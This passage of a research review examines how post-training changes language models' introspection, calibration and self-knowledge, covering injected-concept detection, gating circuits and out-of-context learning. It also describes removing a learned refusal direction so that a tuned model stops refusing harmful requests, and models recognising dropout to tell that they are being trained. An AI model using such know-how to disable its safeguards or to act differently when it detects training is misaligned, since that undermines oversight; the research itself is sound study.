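To find out which part of DPO mattered, Macar and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint further on 5,000 preference pairs, drawn at random from OLMo's own data. They went through the pairs once, using LoRA. For a prompt x with preferred answer y₊ and rejected answer y₋, DPO minimizes

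−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)) ] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The frozen copy is the baseline for both answers. The table shows the results of changing parts of this procedure.

| Training | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 points |
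| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also compares the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected labels shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the labels reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred answers, with a penalty for drifting from the earlier model | −15.6 |
| DPO applied straight to the base model, without SFT | +8.4 |

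The successful versions all compared a better answer with a worse one. Seeing good answers was not enough, because SFT on the preferred answers failed, and the frozen copy was not essential. The comparison also had to favor the better answer, since the shuffled and reversed versions used the same loss and failed. The preferred answers must therefore have shared some quality that mattered for the test.

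That quality was not specific to one domain. The pairs covered code, mathematics, science, safety and several other domains, and removing any one of them left a score between +8.3 and +14.2 points. Training on a single domain gave scores from +3.8 points (safety) to +14.9 (multilingual data). The safety score had a reported uncertainty of 2.7 points, so it is weak evidence that every domain is enough by itself.

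The effect also depended on the training settings, and the gain in OLMo disappeared when β was 0.5 instead of 0.1. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to the Gemma base model, their best score was +4.6 points, about an eighth of the score for Google's post-trained version. They suggest that Google's training included stages or data that they could not reproduce.

### A default "No" and the signals that turn it off

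Macar and colleagues then used transcoders to look for the parts of Gemma that produce a detection. Transcoders are separately trained approximations of parts of a network, and they break its computation into features that are easier to interpret. The researchers found a circuit with two parts.

The first part consists of features called evidence carriers, in the layers just after the injection. Each responds more strongly as injection in certain directions gets stronger. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections or changes of topic. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each contributes very little.

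The second part consists of gates, which are features in later layers that push the answer towards "No". They are most active when nobody has injected anything. An injection activates evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "Yes". When the researchers reset the leading gates to their values from trials without injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into control trials, the model reported a detection up to 25.1% of the time.

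In the base model, the main gate still responded to injection strength, though much more weakly than in the post-trained model. The measurements therefore support a slightly weaker claim than that of Macar and colleagues, who describe this circuit as absent in base models. They also chose which gates to study by how those gates affected the post-trained model's answers, so their search would have missed other features that might carry the same information in a base model.

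In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked directly with attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and used neither transcoders nor an AI judge. Three post-trained models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, had to say which of ten tokens a researcher had altered, or answer "none". A group of 32 heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it reported. When the researchers reset these 32 heads to their values from a run without injection, the model tended to answer "none", even if the later heads still carried the location.

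Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered much. The two results are compatible because Zou and colleagues selected their 32 heads together, and a set of heads can have an effect that none of them has alone. Both teams found that the answer "No" can block a report even when information about the change is present. Zou and colleagues tested no base models, so their results do not show when this arrangement develops.

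### How much depends on the assistant persona

If post-training only taught the assistant character to give a certain kind of answer, the ability should disappear when the model speaks as someone else. Macar and colleagues tested this by giving the post-trained Gemma model the same task in several formats.

Detection was most reliable in the normal chat template. It was lower, but still clearly above zero, in three other formats: plain text without the template, a dialogue in which the user had to detect the injection, and text without any role labels. None of these produced false positives. False positives did occur when the format was a conversation between a researcher called Alice and an AI called Bob, or a request for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state.

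So the ability is not limited to the assistant persona, although it works best there. The post-trained model could still detect injections when it received the task as plain text with "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, the same format the base model had received. The missing template therefore cannot be the whole reason the base model failed.

The results for fiction suggest how false positives arise. A story about an AI examining its own mind is more interesting if the AI finds something. A base model treats every prompt as a document to continue, so it may falsely report a change for the same reason, even when nobody asks for a story.

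### Base models can say where a change was made

A model's answer to a yes-or-no question depends on how ready it is to say yes. Researchers can avoid this by telling the model that one of several sentences was altered and asking which. Base models do much better on this task.

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used meaningless disturbances in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, so the model could not succeed by just saying an injected word. They either set randomly chosen activations to zero (dropout) or added random numbers to the activations, then asked the model which of two sentences they had disturbed. They tested the same OLMo-3.1-32B stages as Macar's group. The base model could already do this almost perfectly when the disturbance was strong enough, and every later checkpoint scored above 95%.

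The same base model answered at chance when shown one sentence and asked whether anyone had disturbed it. So the information was available for one question but had no effect on the model's answer to the other.

The ability to locate a disturbance appeared late in pretraining. OLMo's accuracy stayed around chance for most of the first stage and rose only in the last checkpoints, well after the model could answer simple questions about what the sentences said. The released base model did better still, but it had also been through mid-training and training on long texts, so some of the improvement may have come from selected documents rather than ordinary web text.

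Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared what a base model could report with what its activations contained. They injected a vector into one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. They also trained a linear probe to find the sentence from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

| Stage of pretraining | Probe | Model's own answer |
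|---|---|---|
| Random weights, before training | 37.2% | not reported |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time. A probe could find the location of a disturbance even in a network with random weights, because attention still carries traces of it to later positions. The model learned to use this information in an answer during pretraining, without any chat tuning.

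The result depended heavily on the setup. When Rubin and colleagues injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released base model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%. A low score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Rubin and colleagues also caution that a correct answer does not necessarily mean the model can inspect its own processing in general, because the location of the injection is so easy to read from the activations.

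### What DPO may have changed

Fornasiere's group offers a different account of DPO. After SFT, OLMo said yes more often as the disturbance got stronger, so it already had some ability to detect one. DPO lowered the rate of "yes" with and without a disturbance, and also on questions that had no correct answer, such as whether a coin the model had not seen had landed on heads. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that DPO raised the model's criterion for saying yes without reducing its sensitivity. This also counts against the idea that safety training specifically taught OLMo to deny disturbances.

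This appears to conflict with Macar's finding that the SFT model could not detect injections, but the tasks differ. Macar's group injected meaningful concepts at one layer and judged free-form answers, while Fornasiere's group disturbed every layer and had the model choose between two options.

A higher criterion might also explain part of the change that Macar's group saw. If injection shifted the evidence for "yes" by a fixed amount, a stricter criterion could change the size of the score but not turn it from negative to positive. It could do so if injection made the evidence more erratic. Suppose that the average evidence is the same on both kinds of trial, but that its spread is twice as large after an injection:

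| Criterion (invented example) | Yes on injected trials | Yes on control trials | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 69% | −9 points |
| Strict | 16% | 2% | +14 points |

These numbers resemble the change from SFT to DPO, although only the criterion differs between the rows. A change in criterion would also explain why reversing the preference labels made the score worse, since reversed training would make the model more likely to answer "yes". Researchers could test this explanation by using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to compare the two checkpoints at the same false-positive rate. If the DPO model still detected more injections, it would have become more sensitive as well as more cautious.

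### A signal that fades before the answer

A model may contain a strong signal that something has changed even when it answers that nothing has. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found such a signal in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model. They injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model had to rely on stored activations from the earlier text.

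When they simply asked about an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. They then used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the next-token probabilities the network would give if it stopped there. With some prompts, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three of the model's 64 layers.

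Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised the final probability of "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9% on injected trials, while false positives rose only to 0.8%. An injection hardly changed the answers to factual questions, but it affected the answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In some conditions, those answers changed more than the answer to the question about injection, so part of the effect may be a general response to uncertainty.

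With a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", meaningless filler text of the same length as the explanatory document gave the best accuracy, 84%, so the document's explanation was not always what helped. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which shows that a prompt that brings out the ability in one model can hide it in another.

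In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) saw a similar pattern in two much larger post-trained models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On trials where the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times its level on control trials. It fell again in the late layers. Neither group looked for this signal in base models, so it is unclear whether the fading is a habit that post-training added to an older ability or part of a mechanism that post-training built as a whole.

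### What a correct "yes" shows

Neither large model gave a false positive, in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. But these trials had no injection, so they could not show whether an injection makes a model more likely to say yes in general. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald asked other questions while the injection was active. At one of the better settings, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed on 16.3% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection in itself more often than this, so a general tendency to say yes did not explain the whole effect. At many other layers, however, it said that another model had received an injection just as often as it said so about itself.

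A better score would therefore be the increase in "yes" answers that injection causes on the question about the model itself, minus the increase it causes on a similar question whose answer is no. In small models, this score may be zero. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that a general shift towards "yes" fully explained the apparent detections of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although the model could still pick the altered sentence out of ten with up to 88% accuracy. A follow-up, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), found the same bias on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, but notes that larger models may not have it.

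Detecting a change is also different from identifying it. When Qwen3-235B detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying the concept, and then guesses a common, concrete word. Pearson-Vogel's group found more information about the concept in its smaller Qwen model, which often picked the right one from a list of nine but never picked "cats" or "bread".

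*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections and asks what the detection consists of. The model may represent its own state, as introspection in a strong sense would require, or it may only be sensitive to irregularities and report them when asked, much as it might notice a misprint. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an irregularity can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal state and is not a direct translation of it into words. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it matters for comparing training stages because a model could become sensitive to irregularities by learning to predict text, which often contains things that don't fit their context.

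### Created by tuning or brought out by it

The strongest evidence that tuning creates the ability comes from Gemma. Its base version showed no discrimination at a criterion where even a moderate signal should have been visible, and its main gate responded only weakly. Light DPO training on the base model recovered little of the post-trained version's score. If the mechanism had been complete but unused, light training should probably have recovered more of that score.

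The OLMo results, by contrast, suggest that preference training probably changed how the model used information it already had. Discrimination appeared after a single pass over 5,000 preference pairs, even when the training skipped SFT. The researchers had not chosen the pairs to teach introspection, and pairs about code or mathematics worked too. Such data could hardly teach a network from nothing how to detect a change in its activations, and OLMo's base model could already locate a disturbance.

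Other interventions on post-trained models also suggest that these models can detect more than they usually do. Macar and colleagues found that weakening a model's learned tendency to refuse raises detection. They also found that adding a single trained vector to one layer of Gemma raised detection by about 75 points on concepts not used to train the vector, without false positives. The layers where injection worked best stayed much the same, which suggests that the vector strengthened an existing mechanism. These results do not show that the mechanism existed before post-training.

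Pretraining and post-training probably supply different parts of this ability. Pretraining gives the model a trace of the disturbance and, with the right question, the ability to say where it was. Post-training makes a yes-or-no answer depend on that trace and sets a cautious default. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a parallel case with no injection. In every model, probes could classify negated statements as true or false almost perfectly, but several base models' answers did not reflect this until post-training corrected them.

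A better test would give the base model a few-shot prompt containing several solved trials, some with an injection and some without, before a new trial. If the model then reported injections more often when they were present than when they were absent, post-training would not be necessary for detection. If it failed but could still locate the altered sentence, the case that post-training creates a detection mechanism would be much stronger.

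### Recognising training from the inside

Dropout links these experiments directly to training, because some developers use it during training to make models more robust and normally turn it off when people use the model. A model that could recognise dropout in its activations might therefore know that it was being trained, even without any sign of this in the prompt. This would meet part of Berglund and colleagues' definition of situational awareness, which requires a model to recognise its stage of development.

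Fornasiere and colleagues asked eight post-trained models whether a disturbance was dropout or noise. Qwen3-32B strongly tended to answer "dropout". When the options were "masking" and "jitter" instead, it had almost no initial preference and correctly identified noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 pairs of control labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. According to their technical documentation, none of the eight models had been trained with either kind of disturbance, so Qwen probably connected the words to the effect through text about them in its training data.

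Most of the other models could not do this without labelled examples, and OLMo's accuracy stayed around chance even with them. The researchers did not test base models. Many recent developers train without dropout, and a model trained that way could infer nothing from its absence. A more informative experiment would take a model trained with dropout and compare its checkpoints before and after chat tuning.

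## Confidence in what it has learned, before and after tuning

Post-trained models did better than base models at avoiding wrong names, recognising their own writing and reporting injected concepts, but base models' confidence may better reflect what they have and haven't learned in training. A model trained on a lot of text about Paris and almost none about a village in Peru should be more confident in its answers about Paris than in those about the village. Researchers can check this without asking the model about itself, by measuring the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

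### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. The number correct has a standard deviation of 4, so 76 would be unremarkable, while 60 would show that the model was overconfident.

To summarise calibration in one number, researchers sort the answers by confidence into N groups of equal size and average the gaps between accuracy and confidence:

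ECE = (1/N) · Σᵢ |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

The expected calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, averaged over all its answers. If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right at 80% confidence and 50 of another 100 right at 60% confidence, the gaps are 0 and 10 points and the error is 5 points.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right has an error of zero. Researchers also measure discrimination, the chance that a random correct answer received more confidence than a random wrong one. Tuning could ruin a model's calibration without affecting its discrimination, for example by raising its confidence in every answer.

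### What pretrained models knew in 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labelled each question's possible answers with letters and took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that answer. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, and calibration improved with size and with solved examples in the prompt. Calibration got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, and even the largest model seemed biased against choosing it.

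They also ran a quick test on a version trained with RLHF. It looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment largely fixed this on three different tests. The adjustment was to raise the temperature T, which flattens the probabilities:

p′ᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/T)

At T = 2.5, the value Kadavath and colleagues used, a model that had given one of two answers a probability of 95% would give it about 76%, and the order of the answers would stay the same. This suggests that the RLHF model still had most of the information about which answers were likely to be right, but was overconfident in them. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

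In another experiment, which comes closer to self-knowledge, they trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly (IK stands for "I know"). For each question, they sampled 30 answers and used the number of correct ones to set the training target. When asked which state had established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the largest model estimated an 18% chance of answering correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the hall.

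Such estimates might reflect only how hard a question is for anyone. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Model A was pretrained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and model B on a single pass mixed with a larger amount of ordinary web text. After training both to estimate P(IK), the researchers looked at trivia questions that only one of them could answer.

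| Average estimate of P(IK) | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| Model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was about 6 points more confident on questions it could answer than on questions only the other model could. Difficulty alone cannot produce this pattern, so each model had some information about what its own pretraining had taught it. The effect is small, though, and the models needed extra training to show it. A follow-up gave mixed results. Model B learned to predict B's successes somewhat better than model A did, but the two were equally good at predicting A's.

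### Why predicting text produces calibration

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains why base models tend to be calibrated even though nobody rewards them for it. It compares the model to a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. In pretraining, the loss is higher the less probability the model assigned to the text that came next, so probabilities that are consistently too high or too low increase the loss.

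Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Write p̂(A) for how often the model would produce a text from this set, and p(A) for how often one occurs in the data. Now multiply the model's probabilities for these texts by a factor s and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is

dL/ds = p̂(A) − p(A)

If the model produces these texts too often, the slope is positive and a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. Training should make such an easy improvement, so the gap should be small by the end of pretraining. The argument covers only one threshold at a time, so it is a weaker guarantee than a low ECE.

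Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the idea to free-text answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Even models with under a billion parameters did well, so larger models did not show the advantage that Kadavath and colleagues saw in multiple-choice tests.

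Their theory requires the model to have some information about itself, namely how its own answers will be distributed. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions where it is right 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence would reduce its loss, but it can do so only if it detects, before writing the first word, that a question belongs to this set. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 base models by training a small adapter to predict the model's spread of answers from the question alone. Where the adapter did this well, the model was also better calibrated.

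When models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they usually could not predict the final answer, and even base models were poorly calibrated. On school problems, the base models were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the 50 answers.

A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. If it has not learned someone's birthday, it can spread its probability over the whole year, but any single date it gives will probably be wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there only once, we should expect a base model to make up at least 20% of birthdays. DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, gave three different wrong birthdays for Kalai in three attempts, although the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew.

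The same problem affects questions about training. A base model asked for its cutoff date may write "March 2024" without any sign of doubt, even if it never learned the date. Sampling 50 answers would be more informative. If the answers were scattered over several years, the model probably had not learned the date. If they agreed, it had learned some date, though possibly another model's.

### What tuning does to confidence

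Kalai and colleagues reprint a comparison from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the model was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern more generally and notes that calibration suffers even when accuracy improves.

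Much of this follows from rewarding correct answers. Suppose a model considers answer A 60% likely and answer B 40% likely. If it gives each answer in proportion to its probability, it will be right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always says A, it will be right 60% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model to say A every time. Anyone who samples its answers will then see 100% confidence, although the model has learned nothing new about the question.

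Grading also encourages guessing. Most of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

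If reward is responsible, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) should harm calibration less, because it keeps the prediction loss of pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues found this pattern in three versions of Mistral 7B. The base and SFT models were better calibrated than the version that also went through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. DPO also mattered most for detecting injected concepts in OLMo, so the same kind of training may improve one form of self-report while making another less accurate.

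A related experiment suggests that SFT can also do harm. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could produce answers at stated frequencies. It measured error as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and actual frequencies. If a model should say "red" 70% of the time and "blue" 30%, but always says "red", its error is 0.3. Tuning raised the average error by 0.15 in a Llama model, 0.34 in a Qwen model and 0.26 in a Mistral model whose developer describes only SFT, not RLHF. Continuing to pretrain the Qwen model on code did not raise its error. But following a stated frequency, which the base models also did unreliably, is a different skill from being suitably unsure about a fact.

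The chat template could also cause some of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in the chat format, so they could not separate the template's effect from that of the weights. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) found that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user. A base model reading plain text has no role labels to produce this effect, unless the prompt includes them.

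Some usable information about confidence survives tuning. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2026) had 17 post-trained models play a game in which they could answer a question themselves or pass it to a simulated teammate. To play well, a model had to judge its own chance of being right, but it didn't have to state that judgement. Models tended to delegate the questions they were less certain about. After controls for how hard the questions looked, the correlations between uncertainty and delegation reached at most about 0.3 to 0.5, and the models also relied heavily on superficial signs of difficulty. Some seemed reluctant to delegate at all, which Ackerman attributes to RLHF. The study included no base models, so we can't tell from it whether tuning strengthened or weakened the ability to act on confidence.

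### Comparing stored knowledge inside the models

If tuning mainly changes how models express their confidence, their underlying knowledge should look similar before and after. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of base, SFT-only and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

They located stored facts by causal tracing, using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". The model had to label each one TRUE or FALSE. The researchers recorded its activations on the true statement, then ran the false one again and again, each time replacing the activations at one word and one layer with those from the true statement. They scored each replacement by

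log [ P(TRUE) / P(FALSE) ]

A high score meant that the position carried information the model needed. Averaged over many pairs, the scores formed a map across layers and words. The maps of base and tuned models correlated at about 0.97 or higher in every comparison except one, which involved a Mistral model that could hardly do the task.

These correlations probably overstate the similarity. The words before the city's name are identical in both statements, so replacing their activations changes nothing in any model. The researchers also set all scores in the lower half of the range to zero. A comparison with an unrelated model would show how much of the agreement comes from sharing a base model. The maps show only which layers and words matter on average, not where each fact is stored.

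Activations from the base model nearly always worked when moved into the tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Tuning therefore seems to have kept the old representations usable while adding new ones that the base model could not use.

Du and colleagues calculated a truthfulness direction from the difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements, then tested it as a classifier on topics not used to calculate it. When applied to the tuned model's activations, the base Llama model's direction correctly classified 81% to 99% of statements, within 4 percentage points of the tuned model's own direction. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction also flipped the tuned model's answers about as well as using the tuned model's own. So tuning left this internal sign of truth almost unchanged, even though it changes how confident models sound.

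Refusal was different. The researchers found a refusal direction in the same way, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then either removed that direction from the tuned Llama model or added it. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase like "I can't".

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
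| No change | 98% | 0% |
| Tuned model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction hardly affected the tuned model, which suggests that tuning built much of the refusal mechanism. The result was less clear in a small Qwen model, where removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, nearly as low as the 4% left after removing the tuned model's own direction. Du and colleagues still count this model as confirming their conclusion.

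Finally, Du and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons cause the change in confidence. These neurons make a model more or less certain without changing which token it ranks first, much as temperature does. They took the quarter of neurons in the last layer with the largest output weights, then selected the ten that affected all tokens most evenly. Base and tuned models shared eight to ten of these neurons, with nearly identical weights, so they conclude that entropy neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. But they compared only output weights, so they would have missed any change in how strongly the neurons fire.

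### Whether facts about training are stored the same way

A base model that has read about RLHF probably keeps that knowledge through tuning, as it keeps its knowledge of French cities. This makes it plausible that the facts in a tuned model's account of its training were there beforehand, as the mixed view holds. But Du and colleagues did not test this, because their statements were about cities, numbers, Spanish words and similar subjects. They took one set from the tuning data, but it included facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, which the base model must have read many times. A name that a developer adds during tuning would have no earlier version in the base model.

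Researchers could apply causal tracing to "The maker of Llama is Meta" and "The maker of Claude is Meta", then repeat it with "My maker is Meta". If the base and tuned models had similar causal maps for the statements that name a model, but only the tuned model connected "my" to Llama, then pretraining would have supplied the fact and tuning would have taught the model that it is Llama.

Calibration is even weaker evidence of self-location. A weather program can be calibrated without representing that it is a program, and a model can be unsure about a Peruvian village because the question calls up weak associations. The model need not represent itself as something people trained, or connect its uncertainty to a gap in its training data. A base model can therefore be well calibrated even if it lacks the circuit that post-trained models use to detect injected concepts.

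### Asking a model what was in its corpus

To test whether a model knows what it read, researchers need a record of what it read. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, provide one for nanochat, a family of small models pretrained on an open collection of 97 million educational web documents. They sorted 14,180 questions from two standard datasets by whether the collection contains the answer:

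1. Search the collection for the 100 documents most relevant to the question.
2. Keep the documents that contain the answer's exact wording.
3. Have another language model read the surrounding text and reject coincidences, such as a report of a team's loss to South Carolina when the question asks who won in women's college basketball.

The answer was present for 66.2% of questions in one dataset and 70.9% in the other. As a check, the researchers also tested a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters on the questions whose answers they had not found. It got 0.8% and 1.5% of these right, compared with 19.6% and 11.4% of the questions whose answers were present. Except in the smallest models, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that occurred in more than fifty documents as for those that occurred in one to five.

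Gu and colleagues measured accuracy but did not ask the models about their training data. Their labels separate what a model has read from what it can recall, so researchers could use them to test a model by asking whether an answer had appeared in its training text.

| Type of question | Correct reply | What a correct reply would require |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the corpus, and the model can give it | Yes | Perhaps only confidence in the answer |
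| Answer in the corpus, but the model can't give it | Yes | A trace of having read about it, apart from recall |
| Answer not in the corpus | No | Recognising a gap, or simply being unsure |

The important comparison is between the last two rows, which both cover questions the model fails to answer. If it responded "yes" more often when the answer had been in its training corpus, it would have information about its training data beyond what it can recall.

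A fact's fame could produce the same result, because facts that are common in one corpus tend to be common everywhere. Training two models on different halves of the collection would control for this. Many rare facts would occur in only one half, so the correct answer to the same question would be "yes" for one model and "no" for the other. Knowing which facts are famous could not help either model answer correctly.

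Researchers would need to test each model before and after chat tuning, using solved examples and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They would also have to search the tuning data, which might contain some of the missing answers, and allow for documents that express an answer in different words. Tuning could lower the score even if the model's knowledge stayed the same, because some developers train assistants to say that they don't know details of their training. If the base model could separate the two kinds of question and the tuned model could not, raising the temperature or changing the threshold for "yes" would help show whether the tuned model still had the information.

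## Facts about a model read as documents before chat tuning

Almost all the text about language models in a base model's pretraining data is in the third person. For example, a news article might report that a company trained its chatbot on library books, and that article might end up in the pretraining data for the company's next model. The assistant later developed from that model would have to apply the article's content to itself for this to become training self-knowledge. The closest experiments use other facts, such as the language a chatbot answers in or the cheese it prefers, but they show what a model can do with a description at each stage of training.

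### Chatbots that exist only in documents

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots and wrote a one-sentence description of each, such as that Pangolin answers in German. They trained base GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models on these descriptions as ordinary documents, with no examples of the chatbots' replies. The test prompt then gave a chatbot's name and a question. If it named Pangolin and asked about the weather, the model had to reply in German to pass, although the prompt did not mention German.

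The first attempt failed. Berglund and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 copies of each description for up to five passes, but it answered at most 6% of the test questions correctly. It had scored 2% before this training, and they attribute the difference to noise in the automatic scoring of one task.

They then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". This raised accuracy to 17%. Adding examples of three other chatbots at work, which could teach the model that descriptions predict behaviour, raised it to 37%. Without the rewordings, these examples did not raise accuracy above the 2% baseline. The rewordings also make the test more realistic, because the web usually repeats a fact in many different wordings.

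With both additions, accuracy rose with size, from 10% in the smallest of four GPT-3 models to 37% in the largest. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Chatbot and its task | GPT-3 (175 billion) | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Quokka: always says that it is helpful, harmless and honest | 100% | 98% |
| Raccoon: gives the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 31% |
| Aardvark: gives a country's calling code | 60% | 0% |
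| Narwhal: names the sentiment of a text | 10% | 35% |
| Kakapo: picks out the name in a text | 10% | 0% |
| Pangolin: answers in German | 0% | 0% |
| Albatross: answers incorrectly | 0% | 0% |

Quokka's task, which only requires the model to recite a sentence, was by far the easiest. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to describe a chatbot rather than act like it, even the smallest models learned to do so. A model may therefore be able to recite a fact about a chatbot well before it can act on that fact.

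Two variations brought the setup closer to pretraining. Mixing in ordinary web text until it made up 80% of the training data lowered accuracy only modestly. In the second variation, two invented news sources gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and the training data showed which description was true for 40 of them. When one source was right 75% of the time, GPT-3 repeated that source's description for 92% of the remaining chatbots. Real corpora contain outdated and false claims about AI systems, so a model would need some ability to favor reliable sources to learn the truth about itself from them.

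### From a chatbot's name to "I"

In a harder test, the prompt referred to "Latent's AI assistant" instead of Pangolin. Some documents stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others that Pangolin answered in German, so the model had to combine the two facts. The best model, LLaMA-13B, averaged 9%. Models succeeded mostly on the German task. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Yet in the easier test, with a different prompt, the largest GPT-3 model had almost never replied in German, so the wording of the prompt can hide the ability almost completely.

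Self-knowledge would need a similar chain, from "I am Pangolin" to "Pangolin answers in German". But in both tests the prompt supplied the first link by naming or describing the chatbot, so the model could succeed by playing Pangolin without taking itself to be Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues treat the ability tested as a building block for situational awareness.

The chain may also work in only one direction. After training on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model was no more likely to give his name when asked who the mayor had been. A model that has read "Pangolin answers in German" might likewise fail to conclude from its German answers that it is Pangolin.

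A later, informal experiment tested this second direction with GPT-4o. The researcher trained it on 900 questions and answers describing three invented chatbots, put examples of one chatbot's behaviour into the conversation as GPT-4o's own replies, and asked it who it was. When the replies were in German, the language Pangolin answers in, GPT-4o tended to say that it was Pangolin. The method failed for Axolotl, which prefers words beginning with a vowel, as replies in that style made GPT-4o less likely to call itself Axolotl. The Pangolin result is still informative because nothing in the prompt named the chatbot. But GPT-4o had been through chat tuning and had an assistant persona to which it could attach a new name.

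Documents can also change the outcome of later tuning without giving the model any self-knowledge. Berglund and colleagues first trained LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, then used reinforcement learning to train it to write film reviews. The prompt was in English and mentioned Pangolin. For a review y, the reward was
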